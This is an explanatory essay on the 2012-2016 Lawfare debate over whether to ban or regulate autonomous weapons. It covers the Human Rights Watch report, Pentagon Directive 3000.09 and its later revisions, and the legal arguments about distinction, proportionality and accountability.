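# Regulate or ban? The Lawfare debate on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2016

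## The report and the directive that started the debate

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Navy has had a limited version aboard ship since 1980, but the question of whether the law should allow such weapons reached a wide public only in November 2012. On 19 November, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a fifty-page report. Two days later, the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), Human Rights Watch called the directive the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons.

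Human Rights Watch asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international treaty and national laws. It also asked states to start reviewing technologies that could lead to such weapons, and asked roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct.

Within a week the report had set off an argument on Lawfare, a blog about national security law. One side wanted the treaty, while the other thought it would be better to apply the existing law of armed conflict to each weapon as the technology matured. They also disagreed about what the Pentagon's new directive did.

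### The loop and the law

Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three categories by the human's role. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and fire only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. The group uses "fully autonomous weapon" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent, a threshold that leaves a good deal to judgment.

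The Phalanx, a Navy system from 1980, is a shipboard gun that senses approaching anti-ship missiles or threatening aircraft and fires at them at 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. The Navy says it can autonomously search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill. In defenses of this kind, a person has at most a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, so the human is only barely on the loop. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quoted, said operators of the land-based version, known as C-RAM, have half a second to veto, and he thought few would challenge the machine.

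Human Rights Watch nonetheless classed these defenses as "automatic" rather than fully autonomous. It relied on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between an automatic machine, which runs a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, and an autonomous one, which adjusts to an open and unstructured setting. The Pentagon's definition doesn't make this distinction. Under the directive, a Phalanx that selects and fires on its own targets while an operator supervises is an autonomous weapon system. The two documents therefore classed different sets of weapons as autonomous, which led to much of the later dispute. The Pentagon's own categories can also overlap. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which can fall under several of the department's definitions depending on its operating mode.

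The legal terms in the debate predate it and come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war whatever the weapon. Two of its rules matter most here. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. For instance, a commander may lawfully bomb an ammunition depot, but not if the strike would probably kill too many people in the apartment block next door to justify destroying the depot. No formula exists for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and the two sides disputed, among other things, whether a machine could ever make that comparison.

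Both rules apply to particular attacks, while a weapons review comes earlier. In this legal check, described in Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state determines whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules, and the directive builds on those rules.

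### What the directive required

The department wrote the directive to assign responsibilities and to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to hit. The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons from design to use in the field, but not cyber operations, unarmed drones, mines, or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

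Almost everything in the directive depends on the definitions in its glossary. An autonomous weapon system can, once switched on, choose its targets and attack them without "further intervention by a human operator". The definition expressly includes human-supervised systems, in which an operator can step in and stop an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The machine may still find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target.

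The general rule is that all of these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the rule does not require a human to approve each attack. An officer who decides when to switch on a Phalanx, knowing what it will shoot at, arguably exercises judgment over the use of force without approving individual shots.

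The department then sorted weapons by intended use. Some could go through the ordinary acquisition process, and the rest needed senior approval.

| Kind of system | Intended use | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Any force, lethal or not | Ordinary approval |
| Human-supervised autonomous | Local defense of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack; never selecting humans as targets | Ordinary approval |
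| Autonomous | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against equipment | Ordinary approval |
| Autonomous or semi-autonomous | Anything else | Senior review, twice |

If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its communications link, it was also not allowed to choose and attack targets that no authorized operator had selected.

Senior review meant that the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the system before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they had to verify that the design allowed for appropriate human judgment and included safeguards against failure and tampering, and that the weapon would finish an engagement within the time its commander intended or else break off or seek further human input. They also had to verify that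 there were plans for realistic testing and that lawyers had completed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they needed demonstrated results rather than plans, and a full legal review. The deputy secretary of defense could waive these requirements, except for the legal review, "in cases of urgent military operational need".

The directive required tests of every system's hardware and software, followed by trials under realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, with an analysis of any unanticipated behavior. If a system changed after initial operational testing, testers had to rerun the software checks to confirm that critical safety features still worked. They also had to identify any new state in which the system could operate and test its behavior there. The military services had to certify that operators understood a system's capabilities and could use it lawfully. Controls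 had to be readable to a trained operator, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Commanders in the field needed the senior approval before modifying or using a weapon in a way that took it outside the ordinary categories.

### The exchange on Lawfare

The main contributions came over sixteen months.

- 26 November 2012: Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, opened the argument against a treaty. Kenneth Anderson was a law professor at American University. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia, had earlier held senior policy posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council.
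- 1 December 2012: Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor in chief and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, added his own objections to a ban.
- 5 and 6 December 2012: Tom Malinowski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, replied in defense of the ban. He returned to it on 14 January 2013.
- In the course of the same exchange, John Dehn, who taught law at the US Military Academy at West Point, joined in.
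- April 2013: the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, published Anderson and Waxman's full case for regulation.
- March 2014: Paul Scharre, by then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contributed a post. He knew the directive from the inside: according to the introduction to Scharre's *NOTEWORTHY* commentary (2023), he had led the Pentagon working group that drafted it.

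Anderson and Waxman's first post does not mention the directive, which was then five days old. Wittes (2012) posted the directive's text on Lawfare the next day, in *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"*. The coincidence is striking because the two professors had just urged the United States to develop internal norms for increasingly automated weapons, apply them in its own weapons development, and promote them to other countries.

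### Prohibition, regulation or clearance

Malinowski read the directive as prohibiting lethal autonomy for the time being, and so saw the Pentagon as something of an ally. Anderson called it regulation. Sharkey, who taught at the University of Sheffield and campaigned for a ban, read it as permission to develop the weapons. His fellow campaigner Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read it similarly, as setting a presumption that the United States would develop, deploy and use them.

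Malinowski's reading has some merit. An autonomous weapon meant to kill people fits none of the ordinary categories, so nobody in the department could start formal development of one without approval from its most senior officials. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) said more carefully that, for up to ten years, the department could develop or use fully autonomous systems only if they delivered non-lethal force, unless high officials waived the policy.

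Even this version is overstated. The ten years come from an administrative clause under which the whole directive would lapse in November 2022 if the department had not reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. A lapse would have removed the controls as well, so the date did not mark the end of a moratorium. The ordinary route to a lethal system is approval under written criteria, which is separate from the waiver. None of the criteria rules out lethal force or human targets, and a department that meant to prohibit a class of weapons would be unlikely to list the conditions for fielding one.

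Sharkey and Gubrud were right that the directive allowed autonomous weapons to be developed. But it cleared no particular weapon for development, and any one of three senior officials could refuse approval. Three years later, Gubrud (2015) made the better point that weapons classed as semi-autonomous, including those intended to kill people, do not need the senior review at all. This wide class includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what a human had selected. The human's control then lies in the procedure for firing the missile, and the missile itself may be able to home in on something else.

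The text therefore best supports Anderson's reading of the directive as regulation, which is strict for lethal autonomous weapons and much looser for anything that can pass as semi-autonomous. Later specialist accounts agree that it is not a ban. An article on Lawfare called the belief that the directive bans certain weapons a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the Defense Department. A former official whose office rewrote the policy recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to imagine the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people who worked there thought autonomous weapons were forbidden.

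### The directive since 2012

The Department of Defense amended the directive in May 2017 and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), the new version took account of advances in artificial intelligence, added a senior-level oversight group and clarified each office's responsibilities. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who directed the work, said one aim was a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the department. The revision also applied the department's ethical principles for AI to systems that use it. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision had not radically changed the 2012 policy and considered it an inadequate response to the dangers.

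A larger change may be under way. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It also calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and for systems that are reliable and controllable. A week later Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defense secretary in a letter that a hurried revision which weakened the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

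Confusion about the directive's text persists. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2012 directive does not contain the word "loop", and it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that needs no human command to fire. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill, which NOTUS also covered, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft borrows this phrase from the directive and, like the directive, does not define it in detail.

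The 90 days ran out in early September. Drawing on the Washington Post, the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that the government had still not published a new version by late September, so the January 2023 text was still the latest public version.

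## The case for a ban, and the dispute over protecting civilians

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch predicted that weapons that choose their own targets would kill civilians whom a human soldier would spare. It also argued that even an accurate machine should not decide that a person may die. The Lawfare exchange was mostly about the prediction, although by January 2013 Malinowski was relying more on the moral claim.

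### Why Human Rights Watch wanted a ban

Distinguishing civilians from fighters is hardest where fighters wear no uniform and soldiers have to identify them by their behavior. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognize the mother's fear and the children's game, and hold fire. A machine might register only a person running toward it and two armed people. The group argued that better sensors would not help, because reading someone's intentions depends on understanding emotions, and a machine has none.

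That last step is the weakest. A machine might learn how frightened parents behave from recordings of many such parents, without feeling fear itself. Whether it could do this reliably in a war would have to be tested, since its lack of emotion doesn't settle the question.

Proportionality raised a similar problem. Suppose an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city. Because cars come and go and a school bus might drive into the area, the aircraft would have to keep revising its estimate of civilian deaths and comparing it with the value of killing this leader at this point in the war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed software for such cases, which he called an "ethical governor". It would first check that the law allowed the attack and that the weapon's orders required it, then use an algorithm to weigh the likely military gain against the likely harm to civilians. Human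 Rights Watch replied that this comparison needs human judgment, which no algorithm could capture. Arkin thought it was too early to know whether his design would work.

Compassion is a separate matter because it can save people whom the law does not protect. A child who points a gun at a soldier may be a lawful target, but the soldier might think of his or her own children and try to capture the child or take another route. A robot that followed the law perfectly might shoot. The argument from compassion would therefore hold even if engineers built robots that could comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality.

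Human Rights Watch accepted that robots would also be free of the fear and rage that lead soldiers to attack civilians. Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, pressed this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), citing Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur as places where unchecked emotion had led to horrendous suffering. Human Rights Watch replied in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) with research on soldiers' reluctance to kill, including Second World War interviews suggesting that only 15 to 20 percent of troops fired at the enemy. But that research was largely about shooting at enemy fighters, so the group had to assume that soldiers are even more reluctant to shoot civilians. Neither side had figures on how often soldiers save civilians out of compassion or kill them out of anger or panic.

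Malinowski cared most about soldiers' ability to refuse orders. In his first reply, which Anderson and Waxman (2012) printed in full in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*, he wrote that even the worst dictators have to consider that their troops may rebel or fail to do their duty. Autonomous weapons would give dictators "an army that would never refuse an order, no matter how immoral". Anderson and Waxman answered with the example of Syria, where President Bashar al-Assad was then fighting a rebellion. They doubted that his commanders' consciences would decide whether he used chemical weapons, and they didn't think he needed sophisticated robots to wipe out civilians. Their point about Assad is fair, but it doesn't show that the fear of mutiny never restrains anyone.

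Malinowski also argued that waiting to see how the technology turned out was risky. He thought many countries would be able to field militarily effective robots long before anyone could build lawful ones, and that the United States would then come under great pressure to follow. Once major powers had built the weapons into their arsenals and strategies, and industries had grown up to produce them, it would be very hard to go back.

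This seems to be the strongest practical argument for a ban, since it doesn't require knowing what machines will never be able to do. It also rests on a premise the other side shared. In their 2013 Hoover paper, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman wrote that unlawful autonomous systems are much easier to create than lawful ones. They expected that someone would eventually sell a weapon that fires at whoever is shooting, without regard for nearby civilians. But they disagreed with Malinowski about whether a treaty would stop it.

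### Wittes's test, and Malinowski's first answer

Wittes (2012), in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans to Discriminating and Proportionate Robots?*, used civilian protection as an argument against the ban. Forbidding every weapon that makes its own firing decisions would leave those decisions to humans, with whatever errors they make. He argued that this is defensible only if one is certain that machines would err more than humans in every setting. If machines would do better in even a few settings, more civilians would die there under a ban.

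Wittes then looked for such settings. An undersea weapon that hunts enemy military submarines would put almost no civilians at risk, because so few civilian submarines resemble them. Iron Dome, Israel's defense against rockets, might protect civilians better if its operators did not slow it down. In a war between states, a robot might fire only at soldiers in enemy uniform who are approaching American positions. He posted a video of a factory robot that separates pills by color to show that machines can already sort objects quickly by appearance. He did not argue for building any of these weapons, and called himself agnostic about whether automated firing would protect civilians better than human judgment.

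Five days later, Wittes (2012) published Malinowski's answer, with a rejoinder, in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems*. Malinowski agreed that machines don't act out of anger, panic or fatigue. He added that they can get closer to a target because they don't fear for their lives, and that they process information from many sources faster than people can. But he argued that a remotely controlled weapon has all these advantages while a person still approves each shot. The submarine hunter would work just as well if someone had to authorize the torpedo, and the delay would guard against a malfunction or malware that might otherwise sink a civilian vessel. He saw no reason not to have a human check once the machine had found the target and calculated the likely effects. As for the pills, he saw a huge difference between telling colors apart and telling fighters from civilians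 well enough to be trusted to kill.

He also said that Human Rights Watch had never wanted to ban defenses against unmanned objects such as incoming missiles. The dispute was about machines that decide to launch lethal attacks.

Wittes welcomed Malinowski's narrower version of the ban but didn't find it in the report. The report recommends banning all fully autonomous weapons, including those whose operators have too little time to override them, and it presents Iron Dome as a step toward full autonomy. Malinowski, who had reviewed the report before publication, could point out that it classed such defenses as automatic and that the ban's wording uses the term "lethal force". Still, the recommendation has no exemption for unmanned targets, and readers could reasonably interpret it more broadly than he did. His version removes Iron Dome from the dispute but not the submarine hunter, because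 submarines have crews.

Wittes then gave two examples of why anyone would want to remove the human. The first was a small, quiet weapon that hovers for a long time near a terrorist leader, who lives in a compound with his family and keeps civilians close to discourage drone strikes. The weapon's explosion is too small to destroy the building, and the weapon itself chooses a split second when nobody else is within range. The second was a Hellfire missile that crashes harmlessly into the ground if, during its flight, the risk to civilians rises above the level its operators had accepted.

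Both ideas might well save lives, but they are weaker evidence against a ban than they first appear. In the compound example, a human has already selected the target and the machine only times the attack, so the hovering weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The missile can cancel an attack that a human ordered but can't start one. Wittes regarded firing and not firing as the same decision, but supporters of a ban see them as quite different. A treaty could allow machines to call off attacks but not start them.

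### Who selects the target?

John Dehn tried to clarify what the two men meant by selecting a target. In *John Dehn on Autonomous Robots and Targeting*, he argued that Wittes's robots would not really select anyone. If a programmer tells a weapon to attack people in a certain uniform, or one man with a certain face, a human has selected the target by defining its features and the machine merely finds it. Dehn thought the case was different when a person becomes a lawful target through behavior. Soldiers training to recognize hostile intent keep asking "what if" questions until their instructors tell them to use their best judgment. Dehn doubted that anyone could program a machine to do the same.

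Dehn drew a similar line for objects. A tank or an incoming shell is military by nature, and sensors can often identify it. A white pickup truck or a bridge becomes a military objective only through its use or location, so identifying it as one depends on context. Dehn concluded that Human Rights Watch had generalized from the hardest case, identifying fighters in an unconventional war. He agreed with Wittes that existing law was adequate.

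Malinowski replied on 14 January in *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*, a post introduced by Wittes (2013). He now conceded that fully autonomous robots could sometimes use force lawfully, even against people. But he did not think Dehn's defined features would stay reliable in battle. A robot programmed to attack soldiers in uniform might meet children wearing jackets they had taken from the dead. An enemy that began the day in tanks might commandeer pickup trucks while civilians were also fleeing in pickups.

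The examples show that Dehn's distinction depends on how much can change between the programming and the shot. Little can change while a weapon searches one building for one face for ten minutes, but a great deal can change while it searches a city for a uniform for a week. By the end of that week, the person who defined the uniform may have no idea what it has come to mean.

Wittes had asked whether a machine might do better than a human in some situations, but Malinowski asked whether the world would be better off regulating these weapons or banning them. He observed that four thoughtful people were struggling to define a robot's functions in an academic debate, so writing precise rules for every battlefield would be far harder. A rule requiring a human to approve lethal force would at least be simple.

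Malinowski's test is better for judging a treaty. A ban that gives up some useful weapons can still save lives overall if states could not confine autonomous weapons to the settings where they are useful. Wittes's test depends on the assumption that they could. But Malinowski had no estimate of how many lives a ban would save or lose, and a simple rule can do harm.

### An example with invented figures

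Malinowski and Wittes disagreed about when removing the human would help civilians. A small calculation with invented figures makes the conditions clearer. It assumes 100 strikes in each of two settings. Each wrong decision to fire kills one civilian, and one more dies each time someone walks into the blast area while the weapon waits for a human.

In the compound, a commander has already chosen the target, but civilians constantly move around the target. Each second of waiting leads to one death per 100 strikes, and a human takes ten seconds. The machine makes eight wrong decisions. In the street, the weapon has to tell fighters from civilians, and the machine makes 40 wrong decisions. Few bystanders are moving, so the same ten seconds lead to only one death. In both settings, a person reviewing the machine's proposals catches three out of four mistakes.

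| Who decides | Civilian deaths in the compound | Civilian deaths in the street |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 10 wrong decisions + 10 from delay = 20 | 15 wrong decisions + 1 from delay = 16 |
| Machine needing human approval | 2 wrong decisions + 10 from delay = 12 | 10 wrong decisions + 1 from delay = 11 |
| Machine alone | 8 wrong decisions + 0 from delay = 8 | 40 wrong decisions + 0 from delay = 40 |

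A reviewer can only block attacks that the machine proposes, so review can harm civilians only by causing delay or by blocking an attack that would have protected them. The machine alone therefore does better when the delay leads to more deaths than the reviewer prevents. This happens in the compound, where the reviewer saves six lives and the delay leads to ten deaths, but not in the street, where the reviewer saves 30 lives and the delay leads to one death.

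The result depends on how quickly and accurately the reviewer works. If approval in the compound took five seconds instead of ten, the total would fall to seven and the human check would be worth having. The break-even point is six seconds. But people who work with automated systems tend to trust them too much, which Human Rights Watch itself called "automation bias". A reviewer who caught only two of the machine's eight mistakes would have to answer within two seconds to be of any use.

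Malinowski is thus right wherever a person has time to look at the target, which probably includes most of the situations that worried Human Rights Watch. But exceptions are possible, as Wittes argues, and the clearest are defenses against rockets and missiles, which Malinowski had already excluded from his argument. Attacks on people are exceptions only when seconds matter and the machine rarely errs, and nobody in 2012 could say how common such cases would be.

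### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Anderson wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that the critics on Lawfare had argued mainly about policy and the report's factual premises. Schmitt criticized its legal analysis, accusing Human Rights Watch of blurring two kinds of prohibition. The law bans some weapons outright, such as biological weapons, which no army may use even against enemy troops. It also bans certain uses of otherwise lawful weapons, as when a soldier shoots a civilian with a rifle.

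The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War show the difference between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of one. They were too inaccurate to hit military targets in a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Schmitt argued that, likewise, even an autonomous weapon that can't tell a civilian from a soldier could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes, provided that its operators could confine it to that area. A machine designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could tell civilians from soldiers. The example of the mother and her children is therefore a reason not to use a certain weapon in a certain street, but it doesn't show that every autonomous weapon is illegal.

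He also doubted that human perception was as good a safeguard as the report assumed. Pilots routinely attack targets beyond visual range, where they cannot see anyone's face. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Human Rights Watch had cited the same disaster as a reason for care with automated defenses. The case gives some support to both arguments, because people misread the data, but they did so under the time pressure that automated defenses are built to handle.

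On proportionality, Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future. He proposed that people make the judgment beforehand. A commander might set a low limit on expected civilian deaths for destroying one tank, and adjust it as the campaign changed. The machine could raise the limit within set bounds if it found a group of tanks. Human Rights Watch objected that deciding to deploy a weapon is a different judgment from deciding to attack, because conditions may have changed by the time the weapon fires.

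Schmitt relied most on a duty that *Losing Humanity* had not examined. An attacker must take feasible precautions, including choosing the means of attack that will harm civilians least without giving up the military objective. If a weapon under human control could achieve that objective with less harm to civilians, using the autonomous one would already be illegal. The group replied that some armed forces would ignore this rule and others might be tempted to in dire circumstances.

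Schmitt's distinction seems legally correct, and it refutes any claim that autonomy alone makes a weapon illegal. It is a weaker argument against a new treaty, because states have banned weapons that had some lawful uses. Human Rights Watch recalled that defenders of cluster munitions used to say an army could fire them at an isolated military target in a desert, yet armies fired them widely into populated areas. The legal distinction doesn't settle whether the use of autonomous weapons would spread in the same way, because that depends on how armies behave.

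### Whether a machine may decide

Wittes ended his December rejoinder by asking whether the real aim was to keep humans in the loop even if robots obeyed the law better without them. In January Malinowski largely agreed that it was. He wrote that proportionality means weighing the value of a human life, and asked how readers would feel if a computer had decided that the death of someone they loved was proportionate. He thought this was a moral and political judgment that current law alone might not settle.

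Human Rights Watch had tried to give the same conviction some legal force through the Martens Clause, a treaty clause that invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. More than half of the participants in a survey that Arkin had helped to run found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life, though Arkin cautioned that the sample was better suited to description than to statistics. Human Rights Watch later cited a 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed the move toward fully autonomous weapons.

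Schmitt thought the clause had little remaining role because treaties and customary law now cover weapons so thoroughly. The group answered that no treaty specifically addressed autonomous weapons. Even if the group was right, a poll can show only how many people share a conviction.

Anderson and Waxman rejected the conviction itself. In their view, what matters morally is that something behaves consistently "to a specified level of performance", and the machine or human form it takes is only the "package". They expected people who had come to trust driverless cars and robotic surgery to want the same technology in weapons, and perhaps to find it wrong not to use it. They admitted that the opposing argument is hard to address because it rests on a principle that "one either accepts or does not accept".

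No trial of a weapon could settle this disagreement. A test can show that a machine kills fewer civilians than a soldier does, but someone who thinks that only a person may decide to kill could accept that result and still object. Anderson and Waxman's view is also a moral premise, because no error rate can show that only error rates matter. At most, each side can use evidence to learn what harm its principle would cause. In the invented compound, requiring human approval leads to four more civilian deaths per 100 strikes. Human Rights Watch thought machines were unlikely ever to do better than humans, but wrote in 2014 that the moral objection should outweigh any such benefit.

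## The case for regulation through the laws of war

Judging a weapon by how well it performs requires someone to set a standard and check that the weapon meets it. In their April 2013 Hoover paper, Anderson and Waxman wanted governments to do this under the existing law of armed conflict, and to start at once. They therefore opposed both a ban and waiting until a weapon exists before discussing its legality.

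Engineers settle a weapon's basic design early, and a government that has spent heavily on it will be reluctant to abandon it on legal grounds. Lawyers who see only the finished product may end up justifying it. Anderson and Waxman cited a 2011 report by the British Ministry of Defence, which also told policymakers to take legal advice very early in procurement. They argued in a similar way that the United States should not keep its options open while so much was uncertain, because research decisions that would shape later weapons were already being made and it takes years to influence what other countries regard as acceptable.

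### Small steps and the missing break point

Anderson and Waxman expected autonomy to arrive mostly as a by-product of other improvements. An aircraft that maneuvers too fast for a human controller may need weapons that react just as fast. An enemy can jam or hack a robot's radio link, and one remedy is to let the robot work without it. Anderson and Waxman illustrated the process with small armed robots that scout ahead of soldiers in a town.

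| Step | What the robot does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for enemy weapons and raises an alert | Decides whether to fire |
| 2 | Starts the attack | Can veto it |
| 3 | Fires by itself unless it expects civilian harm above a set level | Rules only on the cases above that level |

In their first Lawfare post, Anderson and Waxman concluded that there would be no "determinate, ascertainable break-point" between human and machine control. Malinowski disagreed, writing in the reply they printed that the US military surely understands the difference between a human making life-or-death decisions and a machine making them.

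The example of the scouting robots supports Malinowski on this point. Between steps 1 and 2, the robot gains the ability to fire without a command, and the army that owns it would almost certainly notice. But the human's role can also shrink while the robot's abilities stay the same. At step 1, an operator who approves every alert out of habit is still formally in charge. Anderson and Waxman warned that a system could become effectively autonomous, whatever its designers intended, if its operators had too little time or training to perform their role.

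Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) explained in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* why outsiders have more trouble telling whether a weapon needs a human operator. Daniel Reisner, their new co-author, had headed the Israeli military's international law department. A system that needs a human and one that doesn't can share basic technology, so a state could probably reprogram one into the other. An observer couldn't tell them apart without knowing a lot about how the army uses them. Malinowski is therefore right that a military knows which of its own weapons can operate without a human, but Anderson and Waxman are right that it would struggle to find this out about anyone else's.

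The blurred line is a problem for regulators too, because under the Pentagon's directive, whether a weapon needs senior approval depends on whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Legal review is less affected, because every new weapon must be reviewed whatever its classification.

### Unlawful by nature, or only in some places

Anderson and Waxman named two rules that can make a weapon unlawful in itself. One prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim them at a specific target and they are as likely to hit civilians as combatants. The other prohibits weapons that by nature cause combatants unnecessary suffering, such as warheads filled with glass that X-rays can't detect. Autonomy alone breaks neither rule, because a machine with reliable enough information can aim at a lawful target, and letting a computer decide when to fire doesn't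 make the wounds worse.

The paper gives the wrong source for the rule on indiscriminate weapons. It cites "Article 54(b)(4)" of the first Additional Protocol, but Article 54 protects food, crops, drinking water and other things that civilians need to survive. The right provision is Article 51(4)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which covers attacks using a means of combat "which cannot be directed at a specific military objective", so Anderson and Waxman may have scrambled the reference. A year earlier, they correctly cited Article 51(4) and (5) in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), a shorter version of the argument for the journal Policy Review. The mistake doesn't harm the argument. It also matters little that the United States never joined the protocol, because *Rule 12* of the International Committee of the Red Cross treats the same definition as customary law, which generally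 binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

The 2014 article added a third rule, against weapons whose harmful effects nobody can control. The standard example is a biological weapon, because nobody can control where a virus spreads. Anderson and colleagues argued that this rule, in Article 51(4)(c), concerns a weapon's effects and not its decisions, so a machine doesn't break it merely because nobody can predict everything it will decide. That reading fits the text, but unpredictable decisions could still be a problem under the rule on indiscriminate weapons, because operators can't reliably direct a machine at a military objective if it often attacks things they didn't intend.

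If a weapon passes these tests, its legality depends on the setting in which it is used, as Schmitt had also argued. Anderson and Waxman concluded that government lawyers would need to test each system to learn what it could do and under what conditions.

This makes the approach depend on testing. The 2014 article conceded that people may be unable to predict fully what a complex system will do, follow its reasoning at the time, or even reconstruct its behavior afterwards. A footnote quoted a Red Cross meeting of experts that had found no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. The article argued that soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they don't understand, and need only a general grasp of its capabilities and limits. That is a good answer only if the machine behaves in battle as it did in trials. If unfamiliar surroundings change its behavior, the trials may not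 have revealed its limits.

### Hard rules instead of programmed judgment

In principle, a programmer could reduce proportionality to a calculation. The machine would estimate an attack's civilian harm and military advantage, subtract one from the other, and hold fire if the difference exceeded some standard of "excessive". But someone would first have to assign values to targets and categories of people, and decide how confident the machine must be before it fires. Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were a long way from doing this for places full of civilians.

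They expected responsible states to avoid the problem at first by programming hard rules. For example, a weapon might be unable to fire, or have to refer the decision to a human operator, if it detected any person within a set radius of the target. This rule is stricter than the law. With nobody nearby, few if any deaths would be expected, so the machine would not have to weigh them against military advantage.

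The radius has to allow for people moving while the missile is in flight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile's fragments can kill at 30 meters, that the missile takes ten seconds to arrive, and that a person can run five meters a second. Someone 80 meters away at launch could be within range of the fragments on impact, so the radius must be more than 80 meters. In a desert, this would restrict the weapon little. In a city, somebody would almost always be inside the circle, so the weapon would hardly ever fire without human approval.

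The rule also does not cover everything the law protects. Proportionality includes damage to civilian property, so damage to an empty clinic beside the target would still count. A weapon meant to kill soldiers would need an exception for them, and would then still have to tell soldiers from civilians.

Malinowski had argued that rules for every contingency would be harder to write than a ban. A hard rule, such as holding fire near any human being, largely avoids this objection because it needs no list of contingencies. It would also protect the children in scavenged army jackets from his example. But requiring an operator's approval whenever a weapon detects people comes close to the human approval that Malinowski wanted. The positions still differ because Anderson and Waxman saw hard rules as a first stage. They wanted research to continue on programming machines to make the law's more difficult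 judgments, and existing law would let a state relax its hard rules whenever it thought its machines were good enough.

### Who answers for a mistake

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the machines worked well. One is that there may be nobody to hold accountable when a machine decides to fire and does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Anderson and Waxman replied that courts could still punish people for grossly improper decisions about design or deployment. They also thought that the critics put too much faith in criminal trials, and that the law protects people best when it binds a whole side in a war through its rules of engagement, planning and weapons reviews. They thought it would be a mistake to give up a real reduction in harm just to ensure there was always a human to blame.

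Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) described how a prosecution would fail. A crime requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, which a machine does not have. A commander who deployed the weapon to kill civilians would be guilty, but one who hadn't foreseen the killing probably would not.

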